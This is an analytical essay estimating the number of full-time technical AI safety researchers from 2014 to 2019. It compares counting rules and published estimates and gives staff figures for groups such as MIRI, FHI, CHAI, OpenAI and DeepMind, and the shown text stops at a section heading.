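# How many people worked full-time on technical AI safety, 2014–2019

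## What is being counted, and who was doing the work

Technical AI safety research is mathematical, conceptual or experimental work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Researchers hope to lower the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. In 2014 two small institutes, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford, did nearly all the work on that risk, technical or not, according to Seb Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2019 several universities and some of the leading AI companies also had people working on it.

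Nobody took a census in those years, so yearly totals have to come from estimates made at the time, staff lists, a database, and growth curves fitted long afterwards. These sources conflict, partly over who should be counted.

### Terms

These counts use "AI safety" in a narrow sense. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines it as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. This definition excludes the safety of self-driving cars and bias in algorithms. McAleese counts both experiments in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data, and purely conceptual work as technical research. Non-technical research covers governance, policy and "meta-level" work such as counting researchers. Robert Wiblin made a similar distinction in 2017 for the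 careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. He separated mathematics and AI research on controlling intelligent machines from strategy research on questions such as regulation.

Farquhar selected by motive as well as subject, including organisations that explicitly set out to reduce the risk from machine superintelligence and excluding people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. One researcher could therefore be included and another excluded even if they published very similar papers on how to inspect a neural network.

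A headcount is the number of individual people, whatever share of their time they give. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one full working week of labour. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics calculates FTE by adding the number of full-time researchers to the hours part-timers spend on research divided by the normal hours of a full-time job. Two people who each give 20 hours of a 40-hour week make a headcount of two but only one FTE. Counts of AI safety researchers often mix the two units. Hilton and 80,000 Hours (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, gave the same estimate as 400 FTE in the summary and as around 400 people a few lines later. The difference matters when some people work part-time, and Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, remarked that the field had a lot of hobbyists.

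The term "researcher" is no clearer. Government statisticians have long argued over it, and their standard handbook, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, discusses whether to count doctoral and master's students. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, follows the manual. It counts people who manage research projects as researchers, puts technicians and clerical staff in a broader class of research personnel, and leaves out canteen and security staff. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, counted more broadly, including anyone with research and development as a primary or secondary part of their job.

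Few AI safety counts explain their choices in this much detail. McAleese's "researcher" includes research engineers and analysts. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), told a reader that he was "quite strict" and left out people still training for a career in the field, as well as his own time writing about it. He was unsure whether to count an AI organisation's operations staff, but thought such doubts mattered much less than the error in the data. That is reasonable for his estimate, which ranged from 100 to 1,500 people, but less reasonable for a field that consisted of a few small teams.

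### The counting rule, tried on a group of ten

Unless the text says otherwise, each yearly figure from here on is a core count, meaning the number of researchers, including PhD students, whose main work on 31 December was technical AI safety. It is a headcount because staff lists give names and job titles but rarely hours. Each core count has a low figure, which includes only people who were clearly doing such work based on the evidence, and a high figure, which adds the doubtful cases. A wide count also includes part-time researchers, interns, support staff and academics in adjacent fields.

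To see how much the rule matters, suppose a group's team page lists ten people: three full-time technical researchers, two PhD students writing theses on AI safety, two researchers who spend half their time on it, an intern who is there from October to December, a policy analyst and an office manager.

| Rule | Who is in | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the team page | All ten | 10 |
| Wide count | All but the policy analyst | 9 |
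| FTE of technical research over the year | 3 + 2 + (2 × ½) + ¼ | 6.25 |
| Core count | Three researchers, two students | 5 |
| Full-time employed researchers only | Three researchers | 3 |

The largest total is more than three times the smallest, though none of the totals is a mistake. Small changes in the facts would change them again. If the manager runs the research projects rather than the office, that person is a researcher under Eurostat's definition. If one student's thesis could just as easily be ordinary machine learning, the core count becomes 4 to 5. If the team page also doesn't show that two of the researchers are half-time, an outsider has to allow for the possibility that they are full-time, and the range widens to 4 to 7. Most of the ranges in the organisation counts come from doubts of this kind.

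Official FTE figures cover a whole year, so a researcher who starts on 1 December adds one twelfth of an FTE to that year. The same person adds a full 1 to a count taken on 31 December, so in a growing field a year-end count overstates the work done during the year. This mattered in 2016 because, by Farquhar's account, most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived right at the end of the year. The advantage of a fixed date is that it gives each person a single main employer. Farquhar noted that several key researchers had moved from the non-profits and Oxford to DeepMind and OpenAI, and anyone who adds up staff lists from different months can easily count them twice.

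### The groups

The oldest group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. In the mid-2010s it did mostly mathematical research and paid little attention to deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent progress in AI.

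The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff included philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. They worked on topics ranging from human extinction to the search for extraterrestrial life, so only some of them belong in a count of AI safety researchers. FHI's list of key papers has separate headings for AI safety and AI governance, but these are not enough to identify whom to count. The safety heading includes two surveys of when experts expected advanced AI to arrive, which are forecasting rather than technical research under the core rule.

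The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. PhD students do much of its research, so the decision to count students matters more at CHAI than anywhere else.

Three companies also had people working on the problem. DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, has belonged to Google since 2014. Google Brain, founded in 2011, was Google's in-house deep learning group. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. (McAleese's table lists 2016, which slightly shifts any growth curve based on founding dates.) All three existed mainly to make AI more capable, and only their small safety teams count here. Farquhar dated the start of industry involvement to 2015.

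The last group is the hardest to count. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, awarded grants in 2015 to academics for work on AI safety. The grantees were spread across many university departments and had no common staff list. They also did not all start when the grants were awarded. Universities take months to pass money on, so Farquhar assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A list of grant-holders from 2015 is therefore poor evidence of who was at work that December. Many of the professors on it probably worked on the project only part-time, which would put them in the wide count but not the core.

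### Why people wanted the number

Most of the interest in the number came from an argument about neglect. 80,000 Hours advises people on which problems to work on if they want to do the most good, and it sets out its method in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The good that one extra person does is the product of three terms:

- scale, or how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem;
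- solvability, or what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve;
- neglectedness, or how large an increase in effort one more person represents.

When N people already work in a field, one more increases the workforce by 1/N, so the 101st person adds 1% and the 1,001st adds 0.1%. If people take the easiest opportunities first, returns diminish as more people join, and 80,000 Hours thinks progress most likely grows with the logarithm of effort. In that case, the value of the next person is proportional to 1/N, so halving the count doubles that value.

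The framework converts the number of full-time staff into a neglectedness score, which falls by two points for each tenfold increase. A problem with 10 full-time staff scores 10, one with 100 scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6. In 2017, Wiblin gave AI risk 8 out of 12 based on funding of $10 million a year. The accompanying estimate of fewer than 100 people would give the same score or a slightly higher one. Counting the imaginary group as 3 rather than 10 changes the score by about one point.

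So people who wanted to recruit for the field had a reason to prefer a narrow definition. 80,000 Hours warns in its framework that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

There is a good case for counting narrowly, though. The framework counts only direct effort, meaning the work of people consciously focused on the problem, and corrects for everyone else under solvability. Suppose 50 people work on AI safety directly, and academics in neighbouring fields unintentionally contribute as much as another 150 would. If only the 50 count, a newcomer is an increase of 2%. But doubling the 50 raises total effort by just a quarter, so the solvability term should be a quarter as large, which brings the 2% down to 0.5%. If all 200 count, a newcomer is an increase of 0.5% and solvability keeps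 its full value, so the two definitions give the same answer. This correction was new at the time. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, February 2017) explained that solvability had until then been a qualitative score.

People usually repeated the headcount without the correction. Wiblin set "fewer than 100 people" beside the billions that companies spent on making AI more powerful, and a reader who remembers that contrast will not remember a solvability score of 4 out of 8. Leech, who collected several of these bare numbers, wrote that they had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on, though he later came to think that they left out too much academic research. A commenter replied that nobody would call animal welfare well served just because many academics study animals. That seems right, but it supports discounting adjacent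 work rather than leaving it out entirely.

None of this shows that anyone deliberately understated a figure, since counting narrowly was also easier. Farquhar, who was not making a headline claim about neglect, left out mainstream computer science partly because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to find. But convenience and advocacy both favored lower numbers, so it is reasonable to read the published figures as closer to a core count than to a wide one.

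Other critics accept the headcount but doubt what follows from it. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework ignores how steeply returns diminish, and that it fits badly where work yields little until someone ties it all together at the end, as may well be the case for AI safety. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns, even where they hold, do not guarantee that an extra dollar does more good in the less crowded cause. 80,000 Hours concedes in a footnote to *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that returns can increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue. By its own estimate, AI safety was still that small in 2017. If returns were increasing at that size, each newcomer was worth more as the field grew, and a lower headcount would have weakened the case for joining.

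## The 80,000 Hours estimate of fewer than 100 people

Wiblin (2017) wrote near the start of *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* that fewer than 100 people in the world were "working on how to make AI safe", and in the summary that fewer than 100 were "directly working on the problem". Both figures are upper limits, and he gave no central estimate. He also didn't break the number down by employer or type of work, or explain whether it included, for example, a professor who spent one day a week on the subject.

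Wiblin treated technical and strategy research as direct work on "the problem", and publicity as an indirect contribution. This suggests that his estimate of fewer than 100 people includes those who studied arms races and regulation but excludes those who only did publicity. It is unclear whether he counted support staff. He wrote that around half the staff of even a research organisation do other jobs, such as accounting and event management, and he thought people underrated these staff. If he counted them, the upper limit on researchers was closer to 50 than 100.

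The estimate probably dates from the first months of 2017. The profile mentions the 60-game winning streak that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo completed that January, but not its match against the top-ranked player Ke Jie in May, and it describes the year's spending as still to come. The estimate is therefore closer to a count for 31 December 2016 than for 31 December 2017. The difference could matter because, by Wiblin's figures, annual spending rose from $3 million in 2015 to $9 million in 2017.

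### What the estimate rested on

Wiblin attached one note, number 4, to both the headcount and the $9 million. The $9 million can be traced to Farquhar's survey of the field's funding, published on 20 February 2017. Leech quotes the survey's grand total as $9.09 million, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) also cites the survey for its figure of about $9 million for 2017.

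The source of the headcount is less certain. The shared note suggests that Wiblin worked from Farquhar's survey or from the list of organisations behind it. He could also have asked the people he interviewed, who included Nick Bostrom of FHI, MIRI's director Nate Soares, the DeepMind researcher Jan Leike, and Daniel Dewey, whose full-time job was finding researchers and funding opportunities in the field. Together they could probably have named most of the people in it.

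As a rough check, $9 million would pay for 60 to 90 people if each cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year including overheads (an assumption, not a figure from Wiblin or Farquhar). That is consistent with "fewer than 100", but the 60 to 90 would include the office managers, who are also paid from these budgets.

The spending total was also based on a fairly broad definition of alignment research. Andrew Critch, who used Farquhar's database in his essay *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, remarked that the database's definition was much more liberal than his own. If Wiblin's headcount followed the same definition, a stricter one like Critch's would have given a lower number.

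### How the figure changed

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), which announced the predecessor of the 2017 profile, put funding at well under $10 million a year but gave no headcount. In 2019 the organisation wrote about funding again, in a line quoted by Leech that groups AI safety with work on catastrophic biological risks. Leech, writing in 2020, paired that line with the 2017 headcount, which suggests that 80,000 Hours had not published a newer one.

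| Date | People | Share in technical research | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | No figure | No figure | Well under $10 million a year |
| Early 2017 | Fewer than 100 | No figure | $9 million in 2017 |
| 2019 | No figure | No figure | Under $50 million a year, in a line that also covers biological risks |
| August 2022 | About 300 (100 to 1,500) | About two thirds | About $50 million in 2020 |
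| January 2023 | About 400 (200 to 1,000) | About three quarters | No new figure |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Hilton produced the figure of 300 for *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published on 29 August 2022. He used AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in the field, and estimated the share of each organisation's listed employees who worked directly on existential risk from AI. This took three or four hours. Hilton warned that the result would be too low if AI Watch lacked organisations, and too high if it listed people twice or still included people who had left. A commenter on McAleese's post had recently found large gaps in the database, which lacked several well-known researchers and whole organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center.

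The table's figures of under 100, 300 and 400 don't reliably measure growth. Hilton changed 300 to 400 on 19 December 2022, less than four months after publishing the first figure, and explained that the change reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. The increase from 2017 to 2022 must include a good deal of real growth, but the figures don't give a usable growth rate because Wiblin gave an upper limit and Hilton a central estimate, and they may have counted support staff differently.

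Replying to a reader of his newsletter, Todd said he was confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, now work on misalignment. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations. By then, 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, but had not published them.

### Hilton's method for the 2023 figure

Hilton spent about two days on the revision and explained it in January 2023 under the heading *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He aimed to count full-time equivalents, including researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on strategy and governance. He excluded people in training, as he had in August, and engineers who built AI systems that safety researchers might use but that had some other main purpose. He also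 excluded work on other harms from AI, even where it might indirectly reduce the existential risk.

He then made three estimates. The first used AI Watch again, this time with the number of staff and researchers at each organisation. The second adapted Leech's model, which counts a share of ordinary academic computer science as well as the staff of the safety organisations. The third used McAleese's list of organisations, with small changes to the categories.

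| Basis | Technical FTE: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's model | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton combined the three numbers by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which gives less weight to one very high value than an ordinary average does. For technical work, the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267 is about 312. The same calculation for governance and strategy gives about 107. The total is 419, of which 74% is technical, matching the published "around 400" and "about three quarters". Ordinary averages would have given a total of 458.

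For the interval, he assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true number follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it.

Most of the increase over the August figure comes from Leech's model. Without it, the geometric mean would be about 229 technical and 111 others, or 340 in all. The technical figure from AI Watch alone hardly changed, going from 200 (two thirds of 300) to a mean of 196. The rise to roughly 300 technical researchers therefore depends on how many academics outside the known safety groups should be counted, and the estimate of that number also has the widest interval.

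Hilton hoped that his errors would roughly cancel out, as they often do in rough estimates. Errors about individual organisations may well cancel out, but an error about what counts as direct work would not, because he applied the same rules to all three estimates, so the final fivefold range looks a little narrow. He said that the choice of rules was part of his uncertainty and that more time would do little to reduce it. The estimate was good enough for his purpose, since the field would look neglected with either 300 or 400 people.

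He estimated complementary roles, such as operations, separately. Using the ratio of all staff to researchers in AI Watch, he got a mean of 770 FTE, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. That interval is too wide to be informative, but adding the mean would have nearly tripled the headline number, so a total can depend heavily on whether it includes support staff.

### Todd's 30 and Vox's 50

Two other figures are closer to a core count because they cover only technical researchers. McAleese's September 2022 list of past estimates includes both. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in a Twitter thread that year that AI safety was far from saturated. He estimated that about 10 groups had about 10 researchers each, or 100 in all, up from about 30 in 2017. McAleese also cites a Vox article that put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020 at about 50.

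The date of the Vox figure is doubtful. The article was probably *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. The EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings on the Effective Altruism Forum, linked to it in November 2020, but the article's web address contains the date 21 December 2018. Unless Vox added the number in a later revision, the figure of 50 is for 2018.

The two sources agree reasonably well either way. Steady growth from 30 to 100 in five years is about 27% a year, which gives 38 in 2018, 49 in 2019 and 62 in 2020. Fifty is somewhat high for 2018 and somewhat low for 2020. The agreement is weak confirmation because the journalist and Todd may have heard their numbers from the same few people.

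Todd's figure for 2022 looks low beside the others. Hilton's estimate of 300 for the same year implied about 200 technical researchers, and McAleese counted 277. Some of the gap comes from independent researchers and students, who don't belong to any of Todd's 10 groups. But the 11 organisations on McAleese's list with at least 10 technical researchers each have 152 between them. Todd was using round numbers to argue that the field needed more people, so he had little reason to look for people he had missed. His figure of 30 for 2017 may also be too low, and he was recalling it five years later.

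### Can both figures for 2017 be right?

Getting from Wiblin's total to Todd's requires removing strategy staff, part-timers and, if Wiblin counted them, support staff. Neither man published what share of the total each group made up. The closest available figure for strategy comes from Hilton's August 2022 split, in which a third of the people did strategy, policy or advocacy. The share in 2017 was probably no smaller. Wiblin's list of the most significant organisations includes FLI, which he described as doing communications and grant-making; a Yale group on the global politics of AI; and AI Impacts, which worked on forecasting. He described FHI and the Cambridge centres as doing both technical and strategy work.

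The table takes three possible totals under 100 and subtracts a third from each for strategy. The last column first subtracts half for support staff, based on Wiblin's remark about research organisations.

| Wiblin's true total | Technical researchers, if he left out support staff | Technical researchers, if he counted support staff |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 63 | 32 |
| 80 | 53 | 27 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |

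If Wiblin counted support staff, a total just under 100 gives almost exactly Todd's 30 without removing any part-timers. If he did not, part-timers have to account for the difference. With a total of 60, only 10 of the 40 technical researchers would have to be part-time, which is easy to believe in a field with many academic grant-holders. With a total of 95, 33 of the 63 technical researchers would have to be part-time, which is hard to believe unless Wiblin counted most of those grant-holders as people working on the problem.

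So both figures can be right, though an upper limit of 100 is compatible with almost any smaller number. Todd's 30 is a reasonable low estimate for technical researchers in 2017. His 2022 figure would have to be doubled to match Hilton's 200, and doubling the 30 as well gives 60, close to the 63 that Wiblin's limit allows if it already excludes support staff. The upper end of this range probably includes some part-timers, so the number of full-time researchers in 2017 is more likely to have been between 30 and 50 than between 50 and 60.

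## Two counts made at the time: the end of 2016 and September 2018

Wiblin and Todd both gave totals for 2017 without saying who worked where. Two other people broke their counts down by organisation or by person. Farquhar's funding survey, which is probably the source of Wiblin's numbers, included staff figures for four organisations at the end of 2016. In March 2019, a user of the online forum LessWrong called SoerenMind posted a count of individual researchers for September 2018.

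Farquhar's figures most likely add up to between 11 and 14 people, and SoerenMind's to about 50. Roughly a third of the increase probably comes from people who were already working in the field in 2016 but whom Farquhar's staff figures leave out. The growth rate calculated from the two totals, more than a doubling every year, is therefore probably too high.

### Farquhar's staff figures

Farquhar's post for AI Impacts was mainly about money and mentioned staff only briefly. MIRI was the largest technical group, with 7 research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. DeepMind probably came next, with 3 to 4 FTEs, most of whom had just joined. He wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". An earlier version of the post is dated 1 February 2017, about a month after the date his figures describe.

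The MIRI figure is the most reliable, because "research fellow" is a job title that outsiders could look up. For the companies, Farquhar warned in a footnote that he was relying on anecdotal hiring information and that Google DeepMind had not confirmed the number.

The DeepMind figure may be more reliable than that warning suggests. Farquhar thanked Victoria Krakovna, who had just joined DeepMind's safety group, among others for comments or help with the post. Business Insider reported her move and reproduced a tweet in which she said she had joined with two other people. It also reported that Jan Leike had joined as a research scientist. Three new members in a team of 3 to 4 is consistent with Farquhar's remark that most of the team was new.

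Farquhar's figure for OpenAI and Google Brain is harder to use, because it is unclear whether he means 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs at each or at both together. His company total is 3.5 to 5.5 FTEs if he means both together, and 4 to 7 if he means each.

Statements from OpenAI's staff suggest that he meant the figure for each organisation, not for both together. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei had joined around July 2016 and also did some work that was not strictly about safety. Christiano first came as an intern. OpenAI's *Team update*, written when it had 45 staff, lists him among the former interns who had become full-time employees. Amodei counted about 55 staff in July 2017, so the update is probably from some months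 earlier. One researcher with other duties and one intern or recent hire come to about 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs at OpenAI alone, which would leave almost nothing for Google Brain if the figure covered both.

With 0.5 to 1.5 at each, the four organisations had 11 to 14 technical researchers between them at the end of 2016. Farquhar gave no staff figures for FHI, CHAI or the academics with FLI grants, so this count does not cover the whole field.

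### Turning spending into people

Farquhar gave only spending for other years. He estimated how much time individual company researchers spent on AI safety, based on conversations with some of them and with people outside the companies. He then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Dividing his figures for industry spending by $300,000 gives roughly the number of full-time researchers he estimated.

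| Year | Industry spending on technical AI safety | Researchers at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.7 million | 2.3 |
| 2016 | $1.6 million | 5.3 |
| 2017 (forecast) | $2.1 million | 7.0 |

The conversion only undoes Farquhar's own multiplication, so these figures are not independent evidence. He called the industry estimates very rough and the 2017 data "a very loose guess".

The 2016 figure helps a little with the question about OpenAI and Google Brain. The middle of the range is 5.5 if he meant 0.5 to 1.5 at each, and 4.5 if he meant both together, so 5.3 is closer to the first. It can't settle the question, because both ranges include 5.3.

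The figure also seems too high for a whole year of work. If DeepMind had one safety researcher all year and three more from the start of November, that comes to 1.5 FTEs, or $450,000. Even if OpenAI and Google Brain each had 1.5 FTEs all year, the three companies would have spent only $1.35 million. Farquhar may have counted a full year's cost for the researchers who joined late, or he may have included company researchers outside the teams he named. If he counted the full year's cost, 5.3 is close to a year-end figure and can be compared with the other year-end counts.

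The forecast of 7 for 2017 was probably too low. By Amodei's account, OpenAI alone would have had three safety researchers by late summer, which leaves four of the seven for DeepMind and Google Brain together. DeepMind already had that many, or nearly, at the end of 2016. Farquhar noted that the companies had made no public commitments to expand their teams, so he had little to base a forecast on.

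The $300,000 applies only to companies. MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and 7 research fellows, or $250,000 per fellow, though much of that went on other staff, offices and events. Farquhar put non-profit technical spending at $0.95 million in 2014 and $1.65 million in 2015, and by his account MIRI was the only non-profit doing technical research. At $250,000 each, that would pay for about 4 researchers in 2014 and 6 or 7 in 2015. He recorded no academic or industry spending on technical work in 2014, but FHI did a little that year. He seems to have counted its whole budget as strategy, so the true number for 2014 is probably slightly above 4.

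These conversions assume that the cost per researcher stayed the same, which it didn't. MIRI (2018) put its spending at $2.1 million in 2017, almost exactly Farquhar's forecast of $2.08 million for non-profit technical work, and at $3.5 million in 2018. Spending rose by two thirds that year, but MIRI reported a gain of only two research staff. It had also raised some salaries, run eight recruitment workshops and enlarged its summer internship programme.

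Moves between employers cause a similar problem. Farquhar pointed out that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his data. For example, a researcher whose cost rose from $30,000 to $300,000 would add $270,000 to the field's spending without adding anyone to its headcount. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016, so part of the rise in industry spending from $0.7 million to $1.6 million came from people changing employers.

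Academics are the largest gap. Farquhar estimated spending on academic technical work at $1.22 million in 2016 but gave no cost per person. At $100,000 to $150,000 each (the assumption used to check Wiblin's $9 million), that would pay for 8 to 12 FTEs. Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes that year. They spent $6.56 million in total, an average of about $131,000. Since MIRI accounted for more than a quarter of the money, many of the rest must have been single grant-holders with perhaps a student or a postdoc.

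### The September 2018 count

In September 2018, SoerenMind counted "37 researchers with safety focus plus MIRI researchers". Most of them did work aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and were at least at PhD level. Another 38 people worked on safety part-time, to varying degrees. SoerenMind gave these figures in answer to a question about how much research in 2018 had gone into making AI more capable and how much into making it safe.

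The post lists no names and gives no breakdown by organisation, but SoerenMind offered to email the spreadsheet. He had also shared it in a Google group on AI safety run by 80,000 Hours, where people who knew the field could have pointed out mistakes. The count is therefore better evidence than a number recalled from memory, even though it was published six months late.

The wording most naturally means that the 37 excludes MIRI's researchers, but it could also mean that the 37 includes them. MIRI's size at the time has to be estimated from its messages to donors. MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight research staff in two years and that a ninth, starting in February 2020, would bring the team to 20, which implies 11 at the end of 2017. MIRI (2018) announced two new full-time researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, on 1 September 2018, which makes about 13 that month.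 The total is therefore about 50 if the 37 excludes MIRI's staff, and 37 if it includes them.

Figures from two other groups support the higher total. Daniel Filan, then at CHAI, replied to the same question that in 2018 CHAI's Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), published that November, is an interview with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team. He described the team as "like six people", with a couple more about to join.

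CHAI and OpenAI together had 14 to 17 people. If the 37 already included MIRI's 13, only 7 to 10 would be left for DeepMind, Google Brain, FHI and every other university and non-profit. DeepMind and Google Brain alone had 3.5 to 5.5 at the end of 2016, before they had much time to grow. If the 37 excluded MIRI's staff, 20 to 23 would be left, which is much more plausible.

A total of 50 also matches the Vox figure, which probably dates from December 2018. The match may not be independent confirmation, because the journalist could have got the number from SoerenMind's spreadsheet or from someone who had seen it.

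"At least PhD level" is also ambiguous, because it could include PhD students or only people who already had a doctorate. Excluding students would have left out a large part of CHAI. The phrase is also a poor description of the engineers some groups were hiring. Ziegler had left his PhD at Stanford after two weeks, and Weinstein-Raun had a bachelor's degree and had worked as a software engineer. SoerenMind wrote "mostly", so the count may include some people like them, but it could easily have missed others. Since both students and engineers belong in a core count, 50 is more likely to be slightly low than slightly high.

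The wide count includes the 38 part-timers, which brings it to at least 88 people. That figure is still narrow, because SoerenMind doesn't mention interns or support staff, and MIRI alone had six interns that summer. If the part-timers gave between a fifth and a half of their time to safety, they would add 8 to 19 full-time equivalents to the 50.

For comparison, another person who answered the question suggested that roughly 10,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities, and would have been surprised if a careful estimate had differed by more than a factor of ten. About 8,500 people attended NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2018. These figures imply one full-time safety researcher for every 200 capabilities researchers, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000.

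### What outsiders could see

Filan explained that even his own group, CHAI, was hard to count because new PhD students arrived in August and interns came for the summer, some of whom stayed longer. His figure of 8 to 11 seems to be an average over the year. A count for 31 December would include all the new students but leave out interns who had left, so it could be higher or lower than his figure.

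The person who asked the question thought the safety field might be small enough to count by hand. Filan doubted that most readers of the forum could do it. He wrote that many organisations were fairly opaque about how many people worked there and on which teams. He guessed that most people didn't know how many interns or new PhD students CHAI took in a year, and he wasn't confident that he could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team himself without someone to catch his mistakes.

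This is a more serious problem for company teams than for MIRI or CHAI. A non-profit devoted to AI safety can publish a list of its researchers, and an outsider who counts everyone on it will be roughly right. OpenAI's update names its new employees but doesn't show which of them would work on safety, and in July 2017 only two of about 55 people were on the safety team. An outsider has to know the researchers or infer their teams from their papers. The questioner replied that someone from each organisation could give an approximate number, as Filan had just done for CHAI. That is probably the best method, although even Ziegler, who sat with the team, gave only an approximate number ("like six").

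### How much of the rise was growth

The two counts can be compared if Farquhar's estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 applies to OpenAI and Google Brain separately, and if MIRI's 13 are in addition to SoerenMind's 37, for a total of 50. In the 2018 column, the figure for the last row of groups is that total minus the figures for the other groups.

| Group | End of 2016 | September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | About 13 |
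| OpenAI | 0.5 to 1.5 | About 6 |
| CHAI, Berkeley branch | No figure | 8 to 11 |
| DeepMind and Google Brain | 3.5 to 5.5 | Included below |
| Everyone else | No figure | 20 to 23, with DeepMind and Google Brain |
| Total | 11 to 14 | About 50 |

The total rises by 36 to 39 people, partly because the 2018 count includes people Farquhar left out in 2016. His figure for academic spending suggests he left out 8 to 12 people there, and FHI adds about three more, since Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler and Owain Evans were doing technical work there. Including these 11 to 15 people, the field had 22 to 29 technical researchers at the end of 2016. The remaining increase of 21 to 28 people is growth.

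On this estimate, about two thirds of the rise came from growth in the field and one third from counting people more broadly. The field grew by at least 70% in 21 months and at most a little more than doubled, or about 37% to 60% a year.

Adding up the growth at individual groups gives a similar figure. MIRI gained about 6 people, OpenAI about 5, and CHAI, which had only just opened in 2016, up to 11. Together they account for 18 to 23 of the new researchers, not counting any growth at DeepMind. A few of these may not be new. Farquhar counted "research fellows" at MIRI, while MIRI's later figures are for "research staff", which may cover more job titles. Stuart Russell and some of his students were also working on the subject before CHAI had many staff.

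The number of academics is the least reliable part of the calculation. SoerenMind probably put most of the professors with FLI grants among the 38 part-timers. If so, fewer than 8 to 12 academics belong in a core count for 2016, and more of the rise was real growth. SoerenMind may also have missed some full-time people in 2018, particularly at universities, in which case the growth was larger than it appears. The estimate of two thirds is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

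If the number grew steadily between the two dates, it would have been 35 to 40 at the end of 2017, within the range of 30 to 50 from the Wiblin and Todd figures. If growth continued at the same rates after September, the number would have been about 55 at the end of 2018. The known hires that autumn also suggest growth. Ziegler expected a couple of new colleagues at OpenAI, and MIRI announced in late November that it had hired the programmer Edward Kmett.

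## Staff lists at MIRI, Oxford, Berkeley and other non-profit and university groups

Only MIRI published enough about its staff for an outsider to count its researchers in every year from 2014 to 2019. It had 3 at the end of 2014 and between 17 and 19 at the end of 2019. The evidence for FHI and CHAI covers only some years, and there is very little for the other groups.

| Group | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
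|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 9–11 | 11–14 | 17–19 |
| FHI, technical researchers only | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 2–5* | 2–5 | 2–7* |
| CHAI | – | – | 1–4 | 4–8* | 8–11 | 8–15* |
| Ought | – | – | – | – | Gap | Gap |
| Academics on grants | 0 | 0 | 0–12 | 0–10* | Gap | Gap |
| Independent researchers | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Each cell gives the low and high core count on 31 December. An asterisk marks a guess for a year without direct evidence, and a dash means the group did not exist yet.

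### MIRI, name by name

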